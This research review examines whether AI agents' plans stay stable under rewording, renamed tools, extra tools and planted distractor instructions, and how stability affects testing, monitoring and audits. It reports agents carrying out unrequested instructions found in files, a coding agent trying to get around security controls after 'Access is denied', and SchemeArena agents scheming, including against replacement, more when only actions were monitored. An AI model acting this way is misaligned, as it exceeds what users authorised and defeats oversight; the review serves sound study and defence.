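Most of the agent studies lack a check of this kind. Kim and colleagues come closest to one. Three members of their research group compared 328 paraphrases with the originals before anyone had tested an agent. They reviewed the cases they disagreed on and accepted 319. The nine doubtful ones all replaced words, such as "pot" with "saucepan". About 113 paraphrases in a sample this size would use synonyms for objects. Even if all nine doubtful cases were among them, only 8 percent of those paraphrases would be questionable, far too few to explain a fall from 89 to 12 percent.

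Some of the synonyms keep the task the same but make it harder to understand, such as "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg. Kim and colleagues kept these old-fashioned words to see whether agents could handle rare but valid names. An agent that fails on "cackleberry" has failed at an unchanged task, but few users would word it that way. The share of rare words in a test therefore affects how unstable an agent appears.

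The robot results don't show that Zhang and Guo's figure would hold up under a similar check. A robot can often do the right thing after a slightly inaccurate instruction because the scene limits what it can sensibly do, but one wrong word in an arithmetic question can change the correct answer. Zhang and Guo used a small language model to catch such errors, and they list human checks as a possible extension of their work.

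A bad paraphrase can also make the task easier, as the Princeton paraphrase that named Paris did, and so make an agent look more stable than it is.

### The newest models

A limited search found no experiment that isolates the effect of rewording on agents built on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialized agents in ALFWorld-Para and both agents in ReliabilityBench use models from 2024. The Princeton study included newer models but compared only their success across wordings.

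*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multi-turn scientific tasks. It compares undisturbed runs with runs that contain a single disturbance, running each version three times with the same tools and settings. It covers disturbances in general, but the same design would suit a test of rewording, because the repeated runs show how much results vary when the input stays the same.

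## Do names, formats and irrelevant details around the task change plans?

The user's instruction is only a small part of what an agent reads. Much of the rest describes its environment, including the names of its tools, the rules for using them and the contents of files. Developers can change this description without changing the instruction, for example by renaming a tool or connecting ten more that the task doesn't need. Meaningless names make language models fail at planning problems they could otherwise solve, although performance fell only slightly for the newest model in the largest test. When the input contains an instruction the task doesn't need, agents often finish the task and carry out that instruction as well.

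### Why names don't matter in a formal problem

Researchers usually write formal planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains it with a delivery problem. One file, the domain, defines the kinds of facts that can hold (a truck is in a city, a package is on a truck) and the actions that change them. A second file, the task, gives the particular trucks, packages and cities, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

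Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are true afterwards. Before a truck can drive from Paris to London, it must be in Paris and a route must connect the two cities. Afterwards, the truck is in London and no longer in Paris.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, write a task as its objects *O*, starting state $s_0$ and goal *g*. A state is a set of facts, and a sequence of actions **a** solves the task if

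$$g \subseteq \Gamma(s_0, \mathbf{a})$$

where $\Gamma(s_0, \mathbf{a})$ is the state after the last action. In other words, every fact in the goal must be true at the end.

Nothing in this definition depends on the names of the facts and actions. An action *a* is possible in state *s* if its preconditions are among the facts in *s*, and it produces a new state *s′* by deleting some facts and adding others:

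$$pre(a) \subseteq s, \qquad s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

Now suppose *f* replaces every name with a new one and never gives two names the same replacement. Both conditions still hold for the renamed facts:

$$f(pre(a)) \subseteq f(s), \qquad f(s') = (f(s) \setminus f(del(a))) \cup f(add(a))$$

The renamed action is therefore possible exactly when the original is, and it leads to the renamed version of the same state. Because this is true at every step, a renamed plan reaches the renamed goal exactly when the original plan reaches the original goal. This requires the replacements to differ from one another. If "in Paris" and "in London" both became "zorp", a package sent from one city to the other would count as delivered before it left.

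A classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using a file that describes the task, uses names only as labels, so renaming doesn't affect its results. A language model has learned what the words usually mean and may rely on those meanings.

### Mystery Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a standard test for planners, a hand rearranges blocks on a table by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking one block at a time. Language models are trained on a lot of text about stacking things, so they might produce a plausible plan from familiar phrases without working out what the rules allow. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested this by disguising the names, an idea from Drew McDermott's Mystery domain in planning research.

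In the disguised version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A plan that starts by unstacking block C from block A, putting C down and picking up A now starts with "feast C from A, succumb C, attack A".

Early models solved few planning problems when the names were disguised. *PlanBench* (2022), the test collection that includes Mystery Blocksworld, reports that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading names and 12 of 600 with random ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that results for ordinary language models remained uniformly poor. The first large improvement came with OpenAI's o1 reasoning models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of problems with the usual names and 52.8 percent of those with disguised names.

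Some of this gap may come from the format rather than the names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) prints a prompt for each version. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, such as that the hand can hold only one block at a time. The disguised prompt lists what must be true before each action and what becomes true or false after it.

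### Renaming harder problems

Corrêa and colleagues avoid this problem by using PDDL files in both conditions and replacing the names of all actions, objects and kinds of facts with random strings. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include running an elevator, pushing boxes around a grid and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Many are far larger than the older tasks. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, whereas the new ones have up to 477.

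Each model had one attempt at each task, without tools, after reading two worked examples from other domains. A program called VAL then checked whether every action in the plan was possible and whether the plan reached the goal. The table gives the number of tasks solved. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won one of the competition's tracks, had 30 minutes for each task.

| Solver | Original names | Random names | Change |
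|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Names affected every language model that could solve any of the tasks, but they affected the strongest much less. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved almost as many tasks as the classical planner.

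The models attempted each task only once, so we can't separate run-to-run variation from these differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks with random names than with the original ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names. A loss of 14 tasks out of 245 could therefore be partly chance. The losses of 53 tasks for GPT-5 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1 are too large to be explained by chance.

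Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Renaming had a small effect on its success rate, but a larger effect on how much a user would pay for tokens and how long they would wait for an answer.

The model may also have recognized some of the problems. Even with every name replaced, it often identified Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and two other domains from their structure in its written reasoning. It never identified the remaining four. With the names replaced, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition may have helped with particular tasks, but it can't be the main reason the total held up, because the model should then have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognize.

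These scores measure whether a model finds a valid plan, so the plan can change without affecting the score. Any plan that reached the goal counted, however long it was. A model could solve a delivery task in 30 steps under one set of names and 60 under another, using a different route and different trucks, and get full marks both times. A tester could easily check for this by running each version several times, translating the renamed plans back, and comparing them with the originals action by action.

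### Renaming a problem bit by bit

Debnath and colleagues made five versions of each of 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names of actions and facts with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, attempted every version at temperature zero. A program checked its plans by carrying them out step by step.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
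|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| A quarter | 62.5% |
| Half | 47.5% |
| Three quarters | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same, so the problems were no harder for a classical planner. The model never declined to answer. Its additional failures came from badly written actions and actions whose preconditions didn't hold, so those plans were invalid, not just longer than necessary.

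The study also shows that a problem's structure is a poor guide to whether a language model will solve it. Debnath and colleagues tested several ways of estimating difficulty without solving the problem. The best was an old planning technique that ignores the facts actions make false and counts the rounds of actions needed before each missing goal fact first becomes true. The sum of these counts ranked problems in three domains in nearly the same order as the lengths of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93. But renaming can't change this estimate, so it couldn't have predicted Qwen's fall from 67.5 to 40 percent.

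The test used only 40 problems. The number solved fell from 27 to 16, and the margins of error for the two results overlap slightly. In a separate comparison, the same model solved 30 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35 percent of disguised ones, the reverse of what one would expect. That comparison is weaker evidence about names because it used different problems for each version, but Debnath and colleagues say they can't explain the result. They didn't have the resources to test leading commercial models.

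### Some names do more damage than others

Random names remove a clue, whereas misleading names provide a false one. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared 20 sets of names on four-block Blocksworld puzzles using QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. It solved 96 percent of the puzzles with their ordinary names. The table shows eight of the sets.

| "Pick up" and "put down" become | Accuracy |
|---|---|
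| "plant" and "harvest" | 5% |
| "open" and "close" | 5% |
| "release" and "grasp" | 7% |
| "prosecute" and "acquit" | 14% |
| "chop" and "serve" | 27% |
| "flixate" and "grample" | 29% |
| "whisper" and "banish" | 48% |
| "tltezi" and "jchntg" | 65% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that names hurt performance most when they fit together into another story, such as gardening or a court case, because the model has trouble ignoring that story. The results mostly fit this explanation. The pair "release" and "grasp" is especially awkward because it reverses the real actions, so the hand "releases" a block to pick it up. But the cooking names also make a coherent story, and the model did about as well with them as with nonsense words.

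The high score for random strings is misleading. With those strings, QwQ-32B recognized Blocksworld and translated the names back, using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of the disguised test was in the model's training data. With the equally meaningless words "flixate" and "grample", the model didn't recognize the puzzle and solved only 29 percent of the problems. A test with random names can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on meaning.

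The researchers also examined how the model represents each action internally as it reasons. At first, "attack" and "illuminate" have quite different representations, even in puzzles where both mean "pick up". The representations become more alike over about the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, and then the similarity levels off. To test whether this change helps, the researchers copied later representations into an early stage of the reasoning. In the settings where accuracy clearly improved, the average gain was only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, so the change by itself explains little of the model's success.

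Models seem to cope with misleading names partly by reasoning for longer. In *EvoPlan* (2026), misleading names were the hardest of four variants for the open model Qwen3-32B. They made its reasoning longer, and the model needed a larger reasoning allowance before a planning system built on it could solve more than 70 percent of the problems. An agent with a tight limit on time or tokens may therefore be more sensitive to names than the same agent with a generous limit.

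The effect can be much larger when someone chooses the names to cause failure. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) gave models 250 problems per condition and used a classical solver to check that every problem could still be solved. On a task where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83 percent of the time with the original names, 73 percent with random English words and 14 percent with the most misleading names. On Blocksworld, its success rates were 89, 56 and 33 percent, in the same order. OpenAI's o4-mini did only slightly worse with the misleading names than with random words on Blocksworld (40 versus 44 percent), but far worse on the door task (16 versus 57 percent).

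Seeing the result of each action before choosing the next helped with the door, and DeepSeek-R1 then succeeded 53 percent of the time even with the misleading names. These figures describe a worst case, since a developer who renames a tool isn't trying to confuse the agent. Like the earlier figures, they measure success rather than the choice of plan.

### When a name is evidence

Formal problems spell out every rule, which makes names redundant, but ordinary software seldom does this. If one tool is called "archive account" and another "delete account", and both are described only as closing an account, the names are the best evidence of which action the agent can undo. An agent that ignored them would do its job worse. Renaming "delete account" to "tool 17" is therefore a relevant change, even though the software works as before, because it removes information that should affect the plan.

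If only part of a problem is renamed, we also can't assume that the new version is equivalent to the original. *EvoPlan* includes a variant of Blocksworld in which the rules use new names but the goal keeps the old ones. Taken literally, the goal is unreachable, because no action has an effect with that name. The solver must first guess which new name matches which old one, and *EvoPlan* adds a separate step to do so. Agents face the same problem whenever users and the software have different names for something, as with the household agents that had to find a "novel" in a world of "books".

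Everyday changes to an agent's environment are much milder than replacing every name. In the Princeton study, no agent lost more than 9 percent of its successes on GAIA when formats changed.

### Tools the task doesn't need

Adding material to an agent's environment gives the agent more to choose from without changing the original names or rules. Irrelevant sentences in a question seem to have little effect, judging by Zhang and Guo's comparison of them with paraphrases. Extra tools can have a larger effect because the agent may include them in its plan.

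*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 300 tasks and added between two and ten tools that resembled the useful ones but weren't needed. For half the tasks, the model wrote the whole plan in advance, including every tool call. For the other half, it read the record of a partly finished run and chose the next one to three actions. A language model judged whether each plan was correct, and could accept a plan that differed from the reference if it would work. The table shows the percentage of correct plans for five of the 12 models.

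| Model | Whole plan, original tools | Whole plan, extra tools | Next actions, original tools | Next actions, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 55.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 67.0 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 | 69.9 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 21.4 | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 32.7 | 31.2 | 72.0 | 72.5 |

GPT-5 lost 22 percentage points when it planned everything in advance and about 7 when it chose only the next actions. Sun and colleagues explain that a long plan offers more chances to pick a wrong tool, and that one wrong choice can spoil the steps that depend on it. The next-action tests cover at most three actions and start from a history in which somebody else made the earlier choices, so an agent working step by step could lose more than 7 points over a whole task.

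The correctness scores also don't reflect some of the changes. When writing whole plans, Qwen3-VL 32B used the unneeded tools almost as often as GPT-5 (108 times compared with 115), but its score fell by only 1.5 points. Two thirds of its plans were wrong even without those tools, so many of the plans that changed were probably wrong already.

An agent can also complete every task while taking unneeded steps. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with 100 invented tools. When the models could see all 100 tools, they completed 83 percent of the tasks and called a wrong tool 1.25 times per task on average. One of the models, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, completed every task but still made 1.1 wrong calls per task. Babu and Iyer counted a call as wrong if it differed from the single sequence they expected, so some of these calls may have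 been harmless look-ups.

When a program showed the models only the one tool they needed next, they completed 99 percent of the tasks and made almost no wrong calls. The program had done the planning by choosing the tool, so the models only had to decide what to enter in it.

A tester can't decide which tools are irrelevant by how closely they resemble the request. Suppose a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m. A tool that deletes calendar events is related to the request but isn't needed. The tool that updates events is needed, but the agent must first search the calendar to find the right event. Choosing tools by matching words can keep the delete tool and leave out the search tool. Babu and Iyer found that showing only the five tools whose descriptions best matched the request worked worse than showing all 100. Success fell to 61 percent, and wrong calls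 rose to 2.36 per task.

### Instructions the task doesn't need

Distractors have the clearest effect on an agent's steps when they are phrased as instructions. Mavali and colleagues built a test from 89 command-line tasks and scored agents on both using a necessary cue and ignoring an unrelated instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to recover records from a damaged database. A file the agent is likely to read explains that the database's log is corrupted and that there are 11 records to find. The same file contains an unrelated instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a new file.

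GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all used the information about the log. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also saved the kernel version, and Gemini called this a "secondary task". Claude Opus 4.7 did not save it, because it hadn't come from the user.

In most of the failures across the ten agents, the agent found the cue, did the work and also carried out the unrelated instruction. The program that checks the database would pass such a run, so a test of task success wouldn't detect the change. Mavali and colleagues detected it by looking for the file that each distractor asks the agent to create.

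This experiment directly measures one step in the plan, which most experiments on stability don't do. Run-to-run variation is also much less of a problem than usual, because an agent is unlikely to create a file with exactly that name and content by chance. The researchers therefore don't need many undisturbed runs to know where the step came from. However, the experiment measures only the added step and doesn't show whether the agent also changed how it recovered the records.

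Models were more likely to carry out distractors that resembled the work or appeared beside a useful cue. MiniMax-M2.7, an open model, left 88 percent of distractors alone when they had no connection to the task, 68 percent when they matched the surrounding files, and 50 percent when they matched the task itself. Two open models carried out the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points more often when a useful cue appeared in the same place than when the distractor stood alone. Mavali and colleagues suggest that an instruction seems more credible when it appears next to something helpful.

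The type of file made less difference, as long as the agent could read it. Agents carried out 53 percent of the distractors in code comments, 66 percent in command output and 73 percent in data files. The rate was only 11 percent for images, videos and similar files, probably because the models often couldn't make out the text.

### Irrelevant detail or competing instruction?

An agent can ignore a stray fact, such as a customer's mention that they are writing from a train, but it has to decide whether to follow a stray instruction. Mavali and colleagues could call the kernel instruction irrelevant because they had written it and knew that it served no purpose. An agent that finds the same line in a company's files doesn't know whether it is a leftover from an old project or something the team expects everyone to do.

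Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the kernel instruction because it wasn't from the user, but the information about the damaged log wasn't from the user either, so the source of the text doesn't settle whether to act on it. The user would want the agent to use the log information, because it helps with the job they asked for, and to leave the kernel instruction, because it adds another job, unless someone with authority over the project requires that extra step.

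Text in the environment can also set limits on how an agent does its job, and ignoring those limits would be over-invariance. Mavali and colleagues cite an OpenAI report about an internal coding agent that got the message "Access is denied" while working on a legitimate task. The agent guessed that security controls were blocking it and tried to get around them, when it should have looked for another way to do the work. The user hadn't mentioned access rights, but the message still limited which plans were acceptable.

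Some instructions could be either a limit on how the agent does its task or an extra task. Several of the distractors in the test ask the agent to keep a log of its session. In many workplaces the log would be pointless, but a bank might require one for every change to its systems. An agent that treats all such requests the same way will sometimes break a rule or do unwanted work. If the agent can't find out who set the requirement, it can ask the user. Asking takes a moment, and the user may not know either, but it is better than guessing when the extra step would send data to someone or delete it.

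Mavali and colleagues tried several prompt-injection defenses, including SIC, which cleans up text before the agent reads it. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIC reduced the share of distractors the agent carried out from 65 to 3 percent, but it also removed the cues, so the share of tasks completed fell from 36 to 1 percent. Another defense, Task Shield, has the model itself judge whether an instruction serves the user's task. With the same model, it reduced the share of distractors carried out to 7 percent, and the agent still completed 33 percent of the tasks. Task Shield worked much less well with the two other models tested, which suggests that it depends on how well the model can already tell useful instructions from unneeded ones.

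## Does plan stability make agents easier to oversee?

An overseer, meaning a person or system that tests, approves, monitors or audits an agent, can examine only some of its runs and has to judge the rest from those. Plan stability makes this inference more reliable, because a run with one wording is then evidence about runs with other wordings. Stability helps most in testing and least where a program can check a rule directly, and it doesn't show that the plan is good.

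### Predictability to an observer

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes two properties that help a person anticipate a robot. The robot's motion is *predictable* if it matches what the person would expect, given the robot's goal. It is *legible* if the person can quickly work out the goal from the motion. The two can conflict. When a person and a robot clear a table together, for example, the robot might reach straight for one of two neighboring objects. That path is the expected one, but the person can't tell at first which object the robot is reaching for. A path that bends away from the other object shows the goal sooner but is less predictable.

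Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, apply similar ideas to whole plans but define the terms slightly differently. A plan is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects for a known goal, and *predictable* if few possible continuations remain after the first steps. A plan can have one property without the other. For example, when two routes are equally sensible, either is explicable, but the observer can't tell which one the agent will take.

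*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a plan that nobody would expect. A robot asked to darken a room can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs, and breaking them may take the least effort if the robot can't easily move around. A robot that broke the bulbs however people worded the request would have a stable plan, but it would still surprise them the first time.

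Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, turn predictability into a probability. If *S* is the starting state, *G* the goal and $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ the agent's actions, then

$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \ldots, a_t)$$

is the chance that an observer who has seen the first *t* actions correctly infers all the others.

Before the first action, this observer knows the goal but not how the user worded it, so instability limits how often any prediction can be right. Suppose a support agent checks identity under 60 percent of the wordings customers use and skips the check under the other 40 percent. A supervisor who knows only that a customer wants to cancel can predict the plan correctly at most 60 percent of the time. In general, if users choose wording *w* with probability $P(w)$ and the agent then follows plan π with probability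 $P(\pi \mid w)$, the limit is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\,P(\pi \mid w)$$

Run-to-run variation lowers the limit in the same way. A supervisor who reads the customer's message can do better, but only after learning which words lead to which plan.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean how well an agent predicts its own failures. They ask the agent to rate its confidence after each task, and a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80 percent. Such an agent could still take steps that surprise the people watching it. A rating given after the task comes too late to prevent a wrongful cancellation, but it can help staff decide which finished jobs to check first.

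### Testing before release

Suppose a tester draws 300 wordings at random from those that customers will use, runs the agent once on each and sees no failures. If the agent fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest *p* that leaves this chance at 5 percent or more is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Running "cancel my subscription" 300 times without a failure gives the same bound, but only for that wording.

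If an agent's failures depend on how a request is worded, testing many wordings can reveal failures that repeating one wording would miss. For example, an agent might always skip the identity check under 5 percent of wordings and never under the rest. If "cancel my subscription" is one of the safe wordings, a tester could repeat it forever without finding the problem. A random sample of 300 wordings would miss it only about once in five million tries ($0.95^{300}$).

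Testers can compromise by using a few wordings several times each. If 5 percent of wordings cause a failure, a tester who runs ten random wordings 30 times each has a 60 percent chance of missing it ($0.95^{10}$). If all 300 runs pass, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence ranges from 1 percent, when wording has no effect and the runs count as 300 separate tests, to 26 percent, when wording fully determines the result and they count as only ten.

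Clean results alone can't show which of these cases applies, but recording the agent's steps as well as its success or failure can help. If the agent's plans differ no more between the ten wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, the tester has some reason to expect the same behavior under an eleventh.

The bound also assumes that the tester samples from the wordings customers really use. Paraphrases from a language model may be tidier than customers' messages, or strange in ways that those messages aren't. For a busy service, a 1 percent bound still allows up to 1,000 of every 100,000 cancellations to go through without an identity check. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs.

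Test results also go out of date. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that evidence supports a claim only about the exact configuration tested. When a developer changes the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow, the affected parts need new tests. An agent whose plans stay the same when tools are renamed would need less retesting after an update, but someone would first have to show that its plans are stable in this way.

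### Approving a plan

Stability matters less when a person approves each plan before the agent acts, because the reviewer can reject any plan that omits a check, however the input was worded. This works only if the agent then follows the plan. Stability matters more when the approval covers future runs. A manager who reads 20 cancellation plans and then lets the agent handle all cancellations alone is inferring, as a tester does, that later plans will resemble the ones already read, usually from a smaller sample than a tester would use.

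Reviewers may also see only the beginning of a plan, and some beginnings reveal more about the rest than others do. Fisac and colleagues showed people a simulated robot that had to visit five or six targets. After the robot had visited none, one or two of them, participants predicted the order of the rest. In one layout, the shortest route starts at target 5 and leaves the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 unclear. A slightly longer route starts at target 1, after which 2, 3, 4 and 5 follow naturally.

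Fisac and colleagues found, in data from 200 participants, that people predicted the order of a robot's remaining moves significantly better when the robot chose its first moves to make the rest clear. The model's estimates of people's success rates also correlated closely with the actual rates (0.87). In a second study with physical robots, people worked more effectively with the predictable robot and preferred it to the one that took the shortest route.

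An agent that can cancel accounts should probably take the steps that reveal its plan before the steps that can't be undone. For example, it could start by asking for the email address on the account, which shows a reviewer that an identity check is under way. A reviewer who doesn't see that step can intervene before the agent cancels the account.

A developer could also build people's expectations into the planner. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the plan π that minimizes

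$$cost(\pi) + \alpha \cdot dist(\pi, \pi_H)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the plan a person expects and α sets how much the expectation counts. This distance runs from the agent's plan to a person's expectation, whereas plan stability compares the agent's plans with one another. The expected plan is also hard to find out. Zhang and colleagues estimate how people interpret a plan by having them label its actions, but Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people can have vastly different expectations about the same task, so a model learned from a crowd may not fit a particular reviewer.

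An overseer may not need to know the exact plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a looser standard, in which all the plans that fit what the observer has seen must be within a set distance of one another. The overseer could then approve the whole group, provided that the distance measure gives enough weight to steps like the identity check.

### Monitoring a run and auditing it afterwards

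A monitor that flags unusual behavior works better when ordinary behavior varies little. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cancellations a day and skips the identity check in one of them. The monitor flags every run with a new sequence of actions. If harmless variation produces new sequences in 20 percent of runs, staff have to read about 200 records to find the skipped check. At 2 percent, they have to read about 20.

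But a program that blocks any cancellation not preceded by an identity check would catch the same run with no false alarms, however much the other steps vary. Pan and colleagues recommend such fixed rules for clearly prohibited actions, enforced by a separate system that the agent can't alter. They also recommend a monitor that checks whole runs for steps that are ordinary individually but together don't fit the authorized task. Stability mainly helps this monitor, which covers problems that nobody wrote a rule for.

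Variation also makes finished runs harder to audit. An auditor investigating a skipped check may run the request again. If the agent makes the check this time, the auditor can't tell whether somebody has fixed the fault or the run just went differently.

Good records can partly make up for unstable plans. Pan and colleagues want each log to connect the task and the system's configuration with the tools used, permissions checked, people involved and effects outside the system, so that an auditor can reconstruct an event without repeating it. If the agent is unstable, the log also has to keep the customer's exact words. If a company stores only summaries to protect privacy, "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" may become the same entry, and an auditor then can't tell that the wording led the agent to skip a check.

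One advantage of audits over tests is that the wordings come from real customers. An auditor who draws 300 cancellations at random and finds an identity check in every one can use the 1 percent bound without worrying whether the paraphrases were realistic.

### Are failures erratic or systematic?

How much an overseer gains from stability also depends on how agents fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

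$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is the error from runs scattering around that average. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

For software tasks, they calculate the score from the share *p* of runs in which an agent's code passes a certain test. The error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The score is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*, so an agent that fails the test every time scores 0, and one that fails in 1 percent of runs scores 0.99.

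Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. They generally collected at least 30 responses per question. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, each agent attempted 500 tasks 30 times. Other evaluations included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training goals. The results cover the models' answers and whether their code passed tests, but they don't cover the models' plans.

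Errors were more inconsistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since these are often the harder questions, the researchers also compared the longer and shorter halves of the responses to each question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors, because a long chain of plausible steps may be able to reach more of the possible answers than a short one.

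Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

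Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would make repeated testing more valuable, because an erratic agent may fail a test it passed before. Combining several attempts would also help. When o4-mini answered science questions, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* but left the bias unchanged. Agents can't always use this remedy, because some actions, such as canceling a subscription, can't be repeated and averaged.

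Critics objected to the conclusion. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions why anyone should be reassured by a model whose errors are tiny and nearly all variance. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that such a model is still preferable, because a wrong goal would not stay the same between runs or over time. The research team also conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency of errors across samples, and that some of its writing had overstated the implications for alignment. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines problems with different causes and remedies.

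Another reason for caution is that the coding formula doesn't separate random failures from deliberate ones. An agent that skips an identity check in 1 percent of runs scores 0.99 on that step, whether it skips the check at random or deliberately.

The split between bias and variance also depends on what researchers hold fixed. An agent that always skips the check for "end my plan" has a bias on that wording, but if researchers pool its runs with those for 99 safe wordings, the same fault counts as variance. In the multiple-choice experiments, researchers similarly pooled 30 answers to each question, three for each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before it. Some of the measured variance may therefore come from irrelevant context, and keeping the prompt the same could remove it.

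### When the agent seems to be watched or tested

An overseer's evidence is only useful if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. A support agent should ignore signs that a run is a test, such as an obviously invented customer name, because company policy requires the identity check either way. If the agent responds to such signs, the sampling argument fails, because all 300 test requests may contain them. Even a random sample would then represent only requests that look like tests, not the ones the agent gets from real customers.

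The closest evidence comes from telling agents that someone is monitoring them. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, study scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. They built 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary job, such as a coding task, and could also advance a hidden long-term goal, such as protecting itself from replacement. They varied four things:

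- whether the prompt gives the agent the long-term goal
- whether it puts the agent under pressure, for example by saying that failure will lead to its replacement
- how much advice it offers on pursuing the goal
- whether it says that anyone monitors the agent's actions, or its actions and reasoning

Adding the long-term goal had the largest effect on all five agents tested. This isn't plan instability, because a goal in the prompt is an instruction. The pressure and the advice are also relevant to the agent's decision. The notice about monitoring is closer to an irrelevant change, because secretly damaging a project is wrong whether or not anyone is watching. Several commercial models schemed more when told that only their actions were monitored. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the agents treated partial monitoring as a constraint to work around.

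These rates don't show how often agents scheme in ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given the goal and a light hint. A language model made the judgments, though they agreed well with those of human reviewers. The scenarios were meant to be solvable without scheming, but people who checked 40 of them rated solvability at only 2.7 out of 4, so some of the covert behavior may have been an attempt to get around a broken task.

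SchemeArena also doesn't show whether incidental wording can make an agent take a harmful action. Testing this would require keeping the goal, pressure, advice and monitoring the same, rewording only the rest, and repeating each version often enough to measure run-to-run variation. A limited search found no such experiment. Until there is one, overseers can audit real runs and compare the agent's behavior in them with its behavior in tests. If the agent sometimes skips a step in real use that it always takes in tests, that would be a warning sign, whatever the cause.

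### A stable agent can be wrong or misaligned

Stability can make a bad agent look dependable. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user wants. They also worry that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, or use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

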